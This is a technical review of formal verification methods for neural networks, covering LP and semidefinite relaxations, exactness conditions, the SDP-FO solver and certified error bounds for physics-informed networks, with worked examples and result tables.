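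| Specification | Network parameters | Gap at a small radius | Gap at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | 860,000 | under 0.9 points | under 0.9 points at 6/255 |
| Sum of two digits | 15,880 | under 1.5 points at 2/255 | about 13 points at 6/255 |
| Pendulum energy | 120 | 3.98 points at 0.02 | 22.05 points at 0.06 |
| Entropy | 15,880 | 19.9 points at 2/255 | almost 44 points at 6/255 |

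The semantic results are the strongest. They were obtained on by far the largest network, and the LP solver took only about 3 to 10 seconds per example. However, the researchers had trained this network to be easy to verify, and the threshold was lenient. They suspected that the product of two probabilities made the digit-sum relaxation looser.

An appendix reports larger gaps of 4.2 points at a radius of 2/255 and 19.9 points at 6/255 for what appears to be the same digit-sum test. With four digits instead of two, the gap was 26.1 points at 2/255.

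For the pendulum, a radius of 0.02 allows a change of about one centimetre in position and 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity. At that radius, the relaxation proved the specification for 70.00% of test states, and the grid search found no violation for 73.98%. The grid search, which Qin and colleagues call exhaustive verification, checks roughly 239,000 points and could miss a state between them where energy rises. It therefore gives an upper limit on the share of test states that satisfy the specification, as an attack does. The relaxation took about a tenth of the time, and this advantage should increase with the number of state variables, because the grid would need many more points.

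The researchers also ran the pendulum test without the semidefinite constraint. They proved 0.9 points fewer at radii up to 0.02 and up to 4.8 points fewer at larger radii. According to their formulas, removing the constraint should make no difference. The energy contains squares but no products of different variables, so a solver can satisfy the constraint by setting the remaining entries of X to their exact products, without changing the energy. The measured gain may therefore come from differences in implementation.

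### Does a higher verified share mean a better model?

Qin and colleagues argued that verification could show which of two models is better when test accuracy could not. They trained two pendulum models and, at a radius of 0.06, verified the energy specification for 64.16% of test states with model A and 34.53% with model B. They then ran each model for 200 steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Model A stayed close to the true trajectory and came to rest, as a damped pendulum should, while model B kept swinging.

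This is weak evidence for the general claim because it comes from only one pair of models. The researchers had also trained model A with penalties for predicting the wrong energy and for letting energy rise, which could explain both its higher verified share and its better trajectory. Model A was worse at predicting a single step, with a test error of 0.072 against 0.054 for model B. Counting how often each model raised the energy on test states might have ranked them in the same order, without any proof.

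The proofs also cover only one step from states near the test examples. During a long run, the predicted state can drift into regions the proofs don't cover.

The numbers are also inconsistent. A specification that holds within a radius of 0.06 must also hold within 0.02, so the grid's share at 0.06 should be at most about 73.98%. With a gap of 22.05 points, the share proved should then be at most 51.93%, but the paper gives 64.16% for model A, the model reportedly used for the comparison. The figure for model B would be consistent with that limit.

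For the semantic specification, the verified share was 93.5% for the first model and 84.3% for the second. The first model had received stronger robustness training. The evidence that it was better is a set of pictures showing both models' decisions on blends of three vehicle photographs, where it confused vehicles with animals less often.

Later work gives some support to the idea that physical consistency helps prediction. *Data-driven discrete-time deep recurrent neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (2026) compares a standard recurrent network with one whose architecture forces it to lose energy. The constrained network had lower prediction errors in every scenario tested, including a robot arm with noisy measurements. This shows the value of building the property into the network, but it doesn't show that using verification to choose between finished models would help.

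Other architectures also guarantee such properties without a separate verifier. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026), the model's energy falls whenever an unforced system is moving. *ECO* (2025) adds a layer that keeps every predicted trajectory within bounds.

These guarantees apply to an energy function the network learned, which may differ from the physical energy. *Poisson-GENERIC Neural Operators* (2026) reports a model that conserved its learned energy to within 10⁻⁸ while the physical energy of the wave it was simulating grew twelvefold in ten frames. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the pendulum's physical energy into the specification.

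### From one pendulum to differential equations

Much of the later work on physical properties concerns physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which approximate the solution of a differential equation. A typical PINN takes a time t and a position x and returns the solution's value u at that point. Researchers judge it by its residual, which is what remains when they put u and its derivatives into the equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual is

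∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x²

An exact solution has a residual of zero everywhere, but training only pushes it towards zero at a finite set of points.

In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), Eiras, Bibi and colleagues bounded the residual over the whole domain. Bunel and Dvijotham, who had worked on the 2019 paper, were co-authors. Their method, ∂-CROWN, first computes linear bounds on u and its derivatives, then uses McCormick envelopes to bound products such as u · ∂u/∂x. It then repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the bound is furthest from the sampled values.

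One of their tests shows why sampling is not enough. For a network that models how a contaminant spreads through groundwater, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21.09 among a million. The smaller sample had missed places where the network failed badly. The certified upper bound was 21.34.

Proving bounds on the residuals of four PINNs, each with only two inputs, took about three days to four weeks per network on a laptop. For Burgers' equation, the certified bound on the squared residual was 0.103, nearly six times the largest value found by sampling.

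A small residual does not by itself mean that u is close to the true solution. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, supply the missing step for several equations:

largest error in u ≤ C × largest residual

The constant C measures how strongly the equation can amplify a disturbance, and mathematicians must derive it separately for each type of equation. This simple form assumes that the network meets the initial and boundary conditions exactly; otherwise, the verifier must bound those errors too. For a two-dimensional Poisson equation, the certified bound was 0.0040 and the measured error was 0.0018. The bound was much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem. At the hardest setting, one of the certified bounds was 0.232, about 190 times the measured error of 0.00122.

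*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to enclose the true solutions of ordinary differential equations, including some that grow to infinity in finite time. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check that computed bounds imply the claimed limit on the residual.

The closest successor to the pendulum specification comes from control theory. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of a system, which proves that the system is stable. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows that a one-sided bound on the residual is enough to prove that a network is a valid Lyapunov function, even if it solves the underlying equation inaccurately. Unlike the one-step pendulum test, this guarantee covers whole trajectories that stay in the verified region.

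### Nonlinear specifications in general-purpose verifiers

Current verifiers can treat the formula for F as extra layers at the end of the network and compute linear bounds for its products, squares and sines as they do for activation functions. They therefore no longer need a specially constructed set C for each specification. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) used this approach on a network that plans the output of power stations from the demand for electricity. The specifications were physical constraints, such as the balance between power supplied and power used. The verifier proved 22 of 23 cases, and an attack found a counterexample in the other. Without branch and bound, the verifier proved only 16.

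*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard language for writing specifications a formal grammar that allows variables to be multiplied together and lets one specification refer to several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included 50 nonlinear cases about adaptive cruise control, available only in the new format. The competition also included power-system networks with up to 680,000 parameters and a Lyapunov stability benchmark whose network has 275 parameters.

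## Why do semidefinite relaxations give tighter bounds, and when are they exact?

For ReLU networks, the 2018 dual method cannot give a tighter bound than the LP relaxation because both treat each neuron separately. Semidefinite relaxations link the neurons by representing products of their values. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced the version that DeepMind later built on. For the two-unit network, this relaxation lowers the bound from 3 to about 2.41, against a true maximum of 2, but it takes much more computation. In 2019, DeepMind researchers found conditions under which the semidefinite bound is exact and developed a looser version that runs on larger networks.

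### From a ReLU to a matrix

The triangle only approximates a ReLU. Three other constraints describe it exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a² = az

The equation makes a equal to either 0 or z, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger one. The limits l and u on an input x become x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu, as for the pendulum. For an input between −1 and 1, this is x² ≤ 1.

Raghunathan and colleagues put the number 1, the inputs and the activations into one vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ. The relaxation lets P be any positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies the constraints, even if no vector v produces it. Qin and colleagues use the same relaxation for the pendulum's energy, but their matrix leaves out the hidden neurons.

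We can think of P as a table of averages. If P is positive semidefinite and has a 1 in its top-left corner, there is a mixture of vectors v for which each entry of P is the average product of two entries of v. The SDP therefore allows mixtures of different values for the whole network, and it enforces each constraint only on average.

### Why the two-unit bound falls from 3 to 2.41

To reach 3, the LP relaxation mixes z = 2 and z = −2 at each unit. The average of z² is then 4 for each unit, so z₁² + z₂² averages 8. But this is impossible, because

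z₁² + z₂² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4

The LP has no variables for squares, so it cannot use this fact. The SDP can. The equation a² = az is the same as (a − z/2)² = z²/4, and the average of any quantity is at most the square root of its average square. This gives, for each unit,

average of a ≤ ½ (average of z + √(average of z²))

Across the two units, the averages of z₁ and z₂ sum to at most 2. The averages of z₁² and z₂² sum to at most 4, so the square roots of those two averages sum to at most 2√2. The output is therefore at most ½(2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP can prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, which neither interval arithmetic nor the triangle relaxation could do.

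Weak duality gives the same bound. We put multipliers of 1/√2 on both ReLU equations, (2 + √2)/4 on x₁² ≤ 1 and √2/4 on x₂² ≤ 1:

a₁ + a₂ + (1/√2)(a₁z₁ − a₁²) + (1/√2)(a₂z₂ − a₂²) + ((2 + √2)/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²)

For values that the network can really produce, the ReLU terms are zero and the input terms are never negative, so this expression is at least as large as the output. Collecting the terms turns it into

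1 + √2 − (1/√2)(a₁ − (z₁ + √2)/2)² − (1/√2)(a₂ − (z₂ + √2)/2)² − ½(1 − x₁)²

This is 1 + √2 minus three squares, so it can never exceed 1 + √2.

The remaining gap of 0.41 comes from errors that cancel on average. The SDP reaches its maximum with an equal mixture of two cases, both with x₁ = 1. In the first, x₂ = 1, a₁ = 1.71 and a₂ = 0.71. In the second, x₂ = −1 and the two activations are swapped. The network cannot produce either case; when x₂ = 1, its activations are 2 and 0. But a₁² − a₁z₁ is −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second, so the ReLU equation holds on average.

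*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) attributes the gap to this kind of cancellation. A stronger SDP, also used in *(DNN)^2* (2026), requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative on average. This would rule out the mixture above, where (a₁ − z₁)(a₂ − z₂) averages −0.21.

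### Gains on random and trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the advantage over the LP can grow with the size of the network. They took d inputs between −1 and 1 and m hidden units, set every weight to +1 or −1 at random, and added up the activations. The LP bound on this sum is at least md/2, because at x = 0 the triangles allow every unit to output d/2 at once. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m equals d, the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound grows at least as fast as √d. The proof does not give the constant, so it does not show how large the gap is for a particular network size.

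They then tested three MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1, none of them trained for this SDP:

- Grad-NN has one hidden layer of 500 units. Its training penalised an upper bound on the network's gradient.
- LP-NN has the same size, and its training used the method of Wong and Kolter.
- PGD-NN is the PGD-trained network described earlier, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units.

As on PGD-NN, the SDP relaxation outperformed the LP relaxation on Grad-NN (80% verified accuracy compared with 3%) and LP-NN (80% compared with 78%), even though LP-NN was trained to make the LP bound tight. The LP works best when few units can switch between active and inactive. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden units could switch in LP-NN, compared with 75% in Grad-NN.

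The SDP also needs limits on the hidden neurons, written as products just as the input limits are. Without them, its verified accuracy fell below 10%.

For a single ReLU, the SDP can be looser than the triangle. Suppose z lies between −4 and 0, so the unit always outputs 0. The limits allow z² to average 4 when z averages −1, and the inequality for a then allows an output of ½(−1 + 2) = 0.5. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) reports a trained network on which the plain SDP verified fewer images than the LP at some radii. Adding the upper side of each triangle to the SDP guarantees a bound at least as tight as either relaxation alone.

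### Conditions for an exact bound

*Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses the Lagrangian of the same quadratic constraints. This Lagrangian contains products such as a₁z₁, so it does not separate into small independent problems like the Lagrangian of the 2018 method. Maximising it could be as hard as solving the original problem. The method therefore allows only multipliers that make the Lagrangian concave, so that every local maximum is also a global one. The Lagrangian is concave when its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is negative semidefinite. The three subtracted squares in the two-unit calculation show that the multipliers used there meet this condition.

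Their main theorem gives a condition under which the best such bound equals the true worst case. Suppose that a search has found an input that is at least a local maximum of the specification function, with no unit exactly at its switching point. For a network with one hidden layer, the theorem uses four quantities:

- g is the gradient of the specification function at that input.
- s is the margin of linearity, which is the distance |z| of each hidden unit from its switching point.
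- c holds the weights of the hidden units in the specification.
- ε is the perturbation radius.

The bound is exact, and the input is the true worst case, if the matrix

diag(|g|/ε) − Wᵀ diag(max(c, 0)/(2s)) W

is positive semidefinite, where diag(·) is a matrix with the given numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Roughly, the gradient times the margin must be at least as large as the nonconvexity times the perturbation size, after adjusting the gradient and margin for the size of the weights. Only positive entries of c add to the nonconvexity. If all of them are negative, the specification function is concave and an ordinary search finds its maximum.

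The original two-unit problem does not meet the condition, because its output does not change with x₂ along the edge x₁ = 1, where the maximum lies. It does meet the condition if we move the centre of the inputs from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and set ε to 0.8. Then z₁ ranges from −0.6 to 2.6 and z₂ from −2.6 to 0.6, so both units can still switch. The maximum output is 2.6, at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 1.8, where both entries of the gradient g are 1 and the margins are 2.6 and 1. The entries of |g|/ε are both 1.25, which exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix subtracted from them, 1. The semidefinite bound is therefore exactly 2.6, while the triangle relaxation gives 2.9 and interval arithmetic gives 3.2.

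The condition is harder to meet in a large network. A single unit close to its switching point makes 1/s very large, and a layer with hundreds of units may well contain such a unit. Deeper networks must satisfy a similar condition for every pair of adjacent layers. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes networks more nearly linear around the relevant inputs, but their experiments do not measure how often the condition holds. They describe their conditions as the first known to guarantee exact verification in polynomial time. This is best read as a claim about ReLU networks, since the 2018 paper had already given such a condition for smooth activation functions and small radii.

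*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a related problem: finding the smallest input change that brings the network's output within a chosen distance of a target. For this problem, the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually loose for deeper networks. In tests on a convolutional MNIST network, it was exact in every case with one layer and in no case with two or more.

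Zhang illustrates the effect of depth by applying a ReLU twice. The second ReLU changes nothing, because the first never outputs a negative number. But if the input lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0, the SDP allows an output of 0.5 from the first ReLU and 0.60 from the second.

The relaxation can be inexact for an ordinary linear specification even when the network has only one layer, as the original two-unit problem shows. More recent exactness results cover narrow classes of network. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions for exactness in single-layer networks where each hidden unit has an input of its own. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) uses a higher-order relaxation and allows each unit that might switch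 between active and inactive to share inputs with one other such unit. The theorem still does not cover the two-unit network, because its units combine the shared inputs in different directions, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

### How diagonal dominance makes the method faster

A general-purpose SDP solver has to work with a matrix that has a row for every neuron. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

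1. **Replace the Lagrangian with a tangent.** A concave function lies below its tangent plane at any point. The verifier can maximise the tangent over the limits immediately, since it is linear. Every choice of point gives a valid bound, so the verifier adjusts the point along with the multipliers.
2. **Split the Hessian.** Products occur only within a layer or between adjacent layers. The condition on the large matrix is therefore equivalent to a set of conditions on smaller matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers. This step does not loosen the bound.
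3. **Require diagonal dominance.** A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, and checking it takes only addition. The method also restricts the extra matrices that link the smaller conditions to diagonal ones, so that their storage no longer grows with the square of the layer size.

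After the third step, a formula sets the multipliers on the limits high enough to satisfy the condition. The verifier can then improve the remaining variables by gradient descent. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and the verifier stops as soon as the bound proves the specification.

Requiring diagonal dominance can loosen the bound, because many positive semidefinite matrices are not diagonally dominant. It doesn't loosen the bound for the two-unit network, since WᵀW is already diagonal. The effect can be much larger for wide layers with weights of mixed sign. For 200 units with 200 inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is about 800, but the absolute values in each row of WᵀW add up to about 2,400. If the ReLU multipliers are all equal, diagonal dominance makes the multipliers on the input limits about three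 times as large as they need to be.

### Results on the three MNIST networks

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on the three networks from Raghunathan and colleagues, at the same radius of 0.1, using all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows verified accuracy, except for the second column, which shows the share of images still classified correctly after a PGD attack.

| Network | After PGD attack | 2019 method | LP | Full SDP, 2019 paper | Full SDP, 2018 paper |
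|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 85.6% | 83.7% | 3% | 82% | 80% |
| LP-NN | 81.3% | 81.0% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PGD-NN | 91% | 33% | 22% | 80% | 82% |

The full SDP results come from the 2018 test on 1,000 images. The 2019 paper appears to have swapped the figures for Grad-NN and PGD-NN.

On LP-NN, the 2019 method left only 24 of the 10,000 images undecided, meaning that the attack failed but the method could not prove robustness. It also did better than the full SDP on both networks with one hidden layer. A weakened relaxation could not outperform the full SDP with the same constraints and images, so something else must have differed.

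Sampling could explain the one-point difference on LP-NN, but probably not the nearly four-point difference on Grad-NN. The attack left 85% of the smaller Grad-NN sample correctly classified, close to the 85.6% for the full test set, so the sample was not unusually hard. The 2019 method also used tighter intermediate bounds, based on linear functions instead of intervals. These could help only on PGD-NN, because the other two networks have a single hidden layer, for which interval arithmetic already gives exact limits. Extra constraints are the most likely explanation for Grad-NN. The 2019 formulation includes limits on the last hidden layer's activations that the 2018 SDP lacked, and an extended version adds the upper side of each triangle.

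The LP figure of 3% for Grad-NN is doubtful. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports 39.5% for the same network and radius, and Batten and colleagues report 35%. These tests used 500 and 100 images. Neither sampling nor better intermediate bounds can explain such a large difference, so the 2019 method's advantage over the LP on this network may be closer to 45 points than 80.

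On PGD-NN, the 2019 method verified 49 points fewer than the full SDP, even though its intermediate bounds were tighter. The shortfall must come from the third step or from a search that stopped before finding the best multipliers. PGD-NN has three hidden layers, so the method imposes diagonal dominance several times, and each condition can loosen the bound. A later solver by Dathathri and colleagues, which does not require diagonal dominance, verified 91% on this network, although it also started from different intermediate bounds. The 2019 method's PGD-NN result also gives little support to the idea that adversarial training makes its bound tight in practice.

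The 2019 method took an average of 130 seconds per image on PGD-NN, compared with 8,100 seconds for the full SDP. That is about 62 times faster, but PGD-NN is also the network where the faster method proved far less than the full SDP. Raghunathan and colleagues had reported an average of about 25 minutes for the full SDP, so the speed-up also depends on how it is measured. Compared with the LP, the 2019 method verified a larger radius for about 40% of the PGD-NN images, and the radius grew by more than 10% for about one image in ten. The method could also run on CIFAR-10 networks with up to 47,000 hidden units, far more than the general-purpose SDP solver could handle.

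## How was semidefinite verification made to fit in memory?

The full SDP relaxation gives useful bounds even for verification-agnostic networks, which are trained without regard to whether they can later be verified. But general-purpose solvers could run it only on networks with about a thousand neurons. The 2019 method reached larger networks by loosening the relaxation. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley kept the full relaxation and replaced the solver. The team included Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had introduced the relaxation. Their solver, SDP-FO (for "first-order"), needs memory roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. On one convolutional MNIST network, it reached a verified accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 0.4% for the LP.

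### Why ordinary solvers run out of memory

Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods. At each step, they solve a system of linear equations to find how every entry of the matrix P should change. For a network with n neurons, P has about n² entries, so the table of coefficients for those equations has about n⁴ entries. The running time grows even faster, as n⁶. With 10,000 neurons, which is small for a convolutional network, the solver would need about 10 million gigabytes of memory.

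A first-order method uses only the gradient at each step, which reduces memory use to about n², the size of the matrix. SDP-FO also avoids storing the matrix during its search, reducing memory use further to a small multiple of n.

This is easier for verification than for SDPs in general, because verification requires only an upper bound on the maximum, not the matrix P that attains it. SDP-FO therefore works only with multipliers and never computes P.

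### From ReLUs to an eigenvalue

The solver starts from the same quadratic constraints as the original SDP but writes the ReLU equation a² = az as the inequality a(a − z) ≤ 0. It also shifts and rescales every input and activation to lie between −1 and 1, so the limits become x² ≤ 1.

Each constraint gets a multiplier that cannot be negative. Adding the constraints to the specification gives a Lagrangian with no terms beyond the quadratic:

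L(x, λ) = c + g·x + ½xᵀHx

Here x holds all the inputs and activations. The number c, the vector g and the matrix H depend on the multipliers λ. By weak duality, the maximum of L over the permitted range of x is at least the true worst case.

As in the 2019 method, this maximum can be hard to find, so the solver bounds it instead. Let v be the vector x with a 1 placed in front, and let M be the matrix that has 0 in its top-left corner, g along the rest of its first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Then L = c + ½vᵀMv. Suppose we have non-negative numbers κ, one for each entry of v, such that diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite. It follows that

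vᵀMv ≤ Σ κᵢvᵢ² ≤ Σ κᵢ

The first inequality follows from the definition of positive semidefinite, and the second holds because every entry of v has absolute value at most 1. The worst case is therefore at most c + ½Σκᵢ.

An arbitrary κ will usually fail the semidefinite condition, but it is easy to repair. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its smallest eigenvalue is at least zero. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) Adding the same number to every κ raises every eigenvalue by that number. If the smallest eigenvalue e of diag(κ) − M is negative, adding −e to every κ is just enough. The bound becomes

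c(λ) + ½ Σ (κᵢ + max(0, −e))

This is valid for all non-negative λ and κ, so non-negativity is the only kind of constraint left in the search. The solver enforces it by replacing any negative multiplier with zero after each step.

The 2019 method met a similar condition by requiring diagonal dominance, which can loosen the bound. The eigenvalue repair does not loosen the best achievable bound. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this bound equals the optimum of the original SDP when both use the same constraints.

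Helmberg and Rendl had published a very similar eigenvalue formulation in 2000, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. One conference reviewer objected that the submission overlooked a whole research area devoted to fast SDP solvers. The paper added a way to run such a method on neural networks with the software used to train them.

### The eigenvalue bound on the two-unit network

In the two-unit network, both activations lie between 0 and 2, so we write a₁ = 1 + p and a₂ = 1 + q, with p and q between −1 and 1. If both product constraints have the multiplier λ and all other constraints have zero, the Lagrangian is

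2 + p + q + λ(1 + p)(x₁ + x₂ − 1 − p) + λ(1 + q)(x₁ − x₂ − 1 − q)

The table shows the bound for several choices. The five values of κ belong to 1, x₁, x₂, p and q.

| λ | κ | Smallest eigenvalue | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.12 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.24, 1.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.41 |

The first row gives the interval bound and the last gives the SDP bound. In the second row, κ fails the semidefinite condition, so the repair adds 1.12 to all five values, which gives a valid but loose bound.

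The repair loosens the bound more in a large network because it applies once for every neuron. With 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 adds 0.5 to the bound, so the solver has to bring the smallest eigenvalue very close to zero.

### Finding the eigenvector without storing the matrix

The solver uses the gradient of the bound to improve the multipliers. If w is an eigenvector of length 1 for the smallest eigenvalue, then e = wᵀ(diag(κ) − M)w. A standard theorem allows the solver to treat w as fixed while differentiating this expression, and most of the computation goes into finding w.

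SDP-FO uses the Lanczos method, which dates from 1950. The method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix, then finds the best approximation to w among all combinations of the vectors this produces. It needs only the matrix's product with a given vector, not the matrix's individual entries.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, can supply these products. The vector g is the gradient of the Lagrangian at x = 0. For any vector r, the product Hr is the gradient of the dot product of r with the Lagrangian's gradient. Computing Hr takes about twice as much work as a forward and backward pass through the network. The Lagrangian consists of ordinary layer operations and elementwise products, so these computations run on the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training. The core of the solver is about 100 lines of code.

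The solver must store one vector of length n per Lanczos iteration. Dathathri and colleagues found that it needed far fewer iterations than the network has neurons.

### Starting point, step sizes and the final check

The search begins with every λ at zero. The best κ for that choice gives each input or activation the absolute value of its entry in g, and gives the leading 1 the sum of these absolute values. When the specification is linear, the resulting bound is the one implied by the intermediate bounds alone, as in the first row of the table. The solver then works to lower the bound.

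Plain gradient steps work badly because the multipliers have very different scales. On PGD-NN, the gradients for the product constraints were around 1,000, while the final multipliers were around 0.01. The researchers therefore used Adam and RMSProp, which adjust each multiplier's step to the size of its recent gradients. They allowed 15,000 steps for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 on CIFAR-10.

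Most of κ is redundant because the multipliers on the limits x² ≤ 1 can do the same job, so some optimal solution has κ at zero in every entry except the one for the leading 1. Early in the search, though, keeping κ prevents the large jumps that negative eigenvalues would cause. The researchers sometimes penalised κ or set it to zero halfway through, which occasionally improved the result.

The Lanczos method can produce an invalid bound. It searches only some combinations of vectors, so it can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue but never underestimate it. The repair may then be too small, and the computed number may lie below the true bound. To get a valid certificate, the researchers recomputed the eigenvalue at the end with a full eigendecomposition, which is exact apart from rounding error.

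For CNN-A-Mix, a CIFAR-10 network described below, 200 Lanczos iterations took about 0.1 seconds and the full decomposition took 5 minutes. The two bounds differed by 0.14 on average. The average distance between the verified bound and the attack's result was 0.60, so the difference between the two bounds was large enough to change the verdict on some images. DeepMind released the solver in jax_verify, an open-source library of verification methods. According to the library's *SDP Verification* page, the solver's default settings also use Lanczos for the optimization steps and the full decomposition to evaluate the bound.

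The last step, a standard eigendecomposition, needs the whole matrix in memory, so the claim of linear memory use holds only for the search. The matrix takes about 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 neurons but 8,000 gigabytes for a million. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one decomposition may be infeasible for larger models, and suggest using known bounds on the error of the Lanczos method instead. Those bounds hold with high confidence rather than certainty, so the certificate would no longer be a strict proof.

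### Results on image classifiers

The main tests used two convolutional designs. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. "Adv" in a network's name means the researchers trained it on PGD attacks, and "Mix" means they gave equal weight to attacked and ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, they normally trained with a radius slightly above the test radius of 2/255. For networks whose names end in "-4", they doubled the training radius.

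Two of the fully connected networks, MLP-Adv-B and MLP-Nor, come from Salman and colleagues and have two hidden layers of 100 units. MLP-Nor had only ordinary training. The table shows verified accuracy for the LP and SDP-FO, and the share of images still classified correctly after a PGD attack. All results use the same 500 test images from each dataset.

| Network | Radius | LP | SDP-FO | After PGD attack |
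|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| Grad-NN | 0.1 | 39.5% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| LP-NN | 0.1 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| PGD-NN | 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MLP-Adv-B | 0.1 | 33.2% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| MLP-Nor | 0.05 | 1.8% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 26.8% | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 20.4% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
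| CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

SDP-FO did better than the LP on every network. Its advantage was largest where training had done least to help verification, and it almost vanished on LP-NN, whose training had made the LP bound tight. Training with a larger attack radius also narrowed the gap. On CNN-A-Adv-4, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way and reported in an appendix, the LP verified 38.9% of images and SDP-FO 40.0%. But that network classified only 56.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the same design trained at the usual radius.

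The appendix also reports results for larger perturbations. For an MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.3, SDP-FO verified 43.4% of images at that radius and the LP verified 0.2%, while the network classified 80.0% correctly under the attack. For an adversarially trained CNN-A on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, SDP-FO verified 18.0% and the LP verified 3.8%, while the network classified 30.6% correctly under the attack.

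The paper may mislabel one of its headline results. The abstract reports an improvement from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10, and the introduction attributes it to adversarial training alone, but the main table gives those figures (5.8% and 39.6%) for CNN-A-Mix. The appendix repeats them for CNN-A-Adv, probably because of a copying error.

SDP-FO improved memory use more than speed. On one P100 GPU, it took up to 15 minutes per instance for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones, although most runs finished sooner. The interior-point solver had averaged 25 minutes on a four-core processor for the small networks. In the released code, an instance is a single verification problem, such as one image and one wrong label. If the paper uses the word the same way, fully checking one ten-class image against a convolutional network could take up to 27 hours.

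### How much of the gain came from the solver?

SDP-FO verified 91.0% on PGD-NN, compared with 82% for the interior-point solver in 2018. Most of the improvement came from better intermediate bounds. With interval arithmetic bounds, which the 2018 test also used, SDP-FO verified 83.0%. CROWN bounds raised this to 91.2%, slightly above the 91.0% in the main table.

Dathathri and colleagues ran SDP-FO and an interior-point solver on ten PGD-NN problems with equivalent constraints. The interior-point bound was on average 0.80 above the value that the attack found, and SDP-FO's bound was 0.10 higher still. SDP-FO therefore came close to the best bound that the relaxation allows, at least on a network small enough for this comparison.

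On Grad-NN, SDP-FO verified 85.2% of test examples and the older solver 80%. Extra limits on the last hidden layer may have tightened the relaxation, as with the 2019 method. Better intermediate bounds cannot explain the gap, since the network has a single hidden layer. One reviewer doubted that different test samples could account for it, and the doubt seems justified because the attack succeeded about equally often on both samples.

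### Do intermediate bounds explain the different LP scores?

Salman and colleagues had already run the LP on MLP-Adv-B and MLP-Nor, with different results. They tried a version that solves a separate LP for the limits of every hidden neuron, and also Wong and Kolter's one-pass method. In terms of verified accuracy, the scores compare as follows:

| Network | Wong and Kolter's method | LP in the SDP-FO paper | LP with the tightest limits |
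|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv-B, radius 0.1 | 28.7% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| MLP-Nor, radius 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

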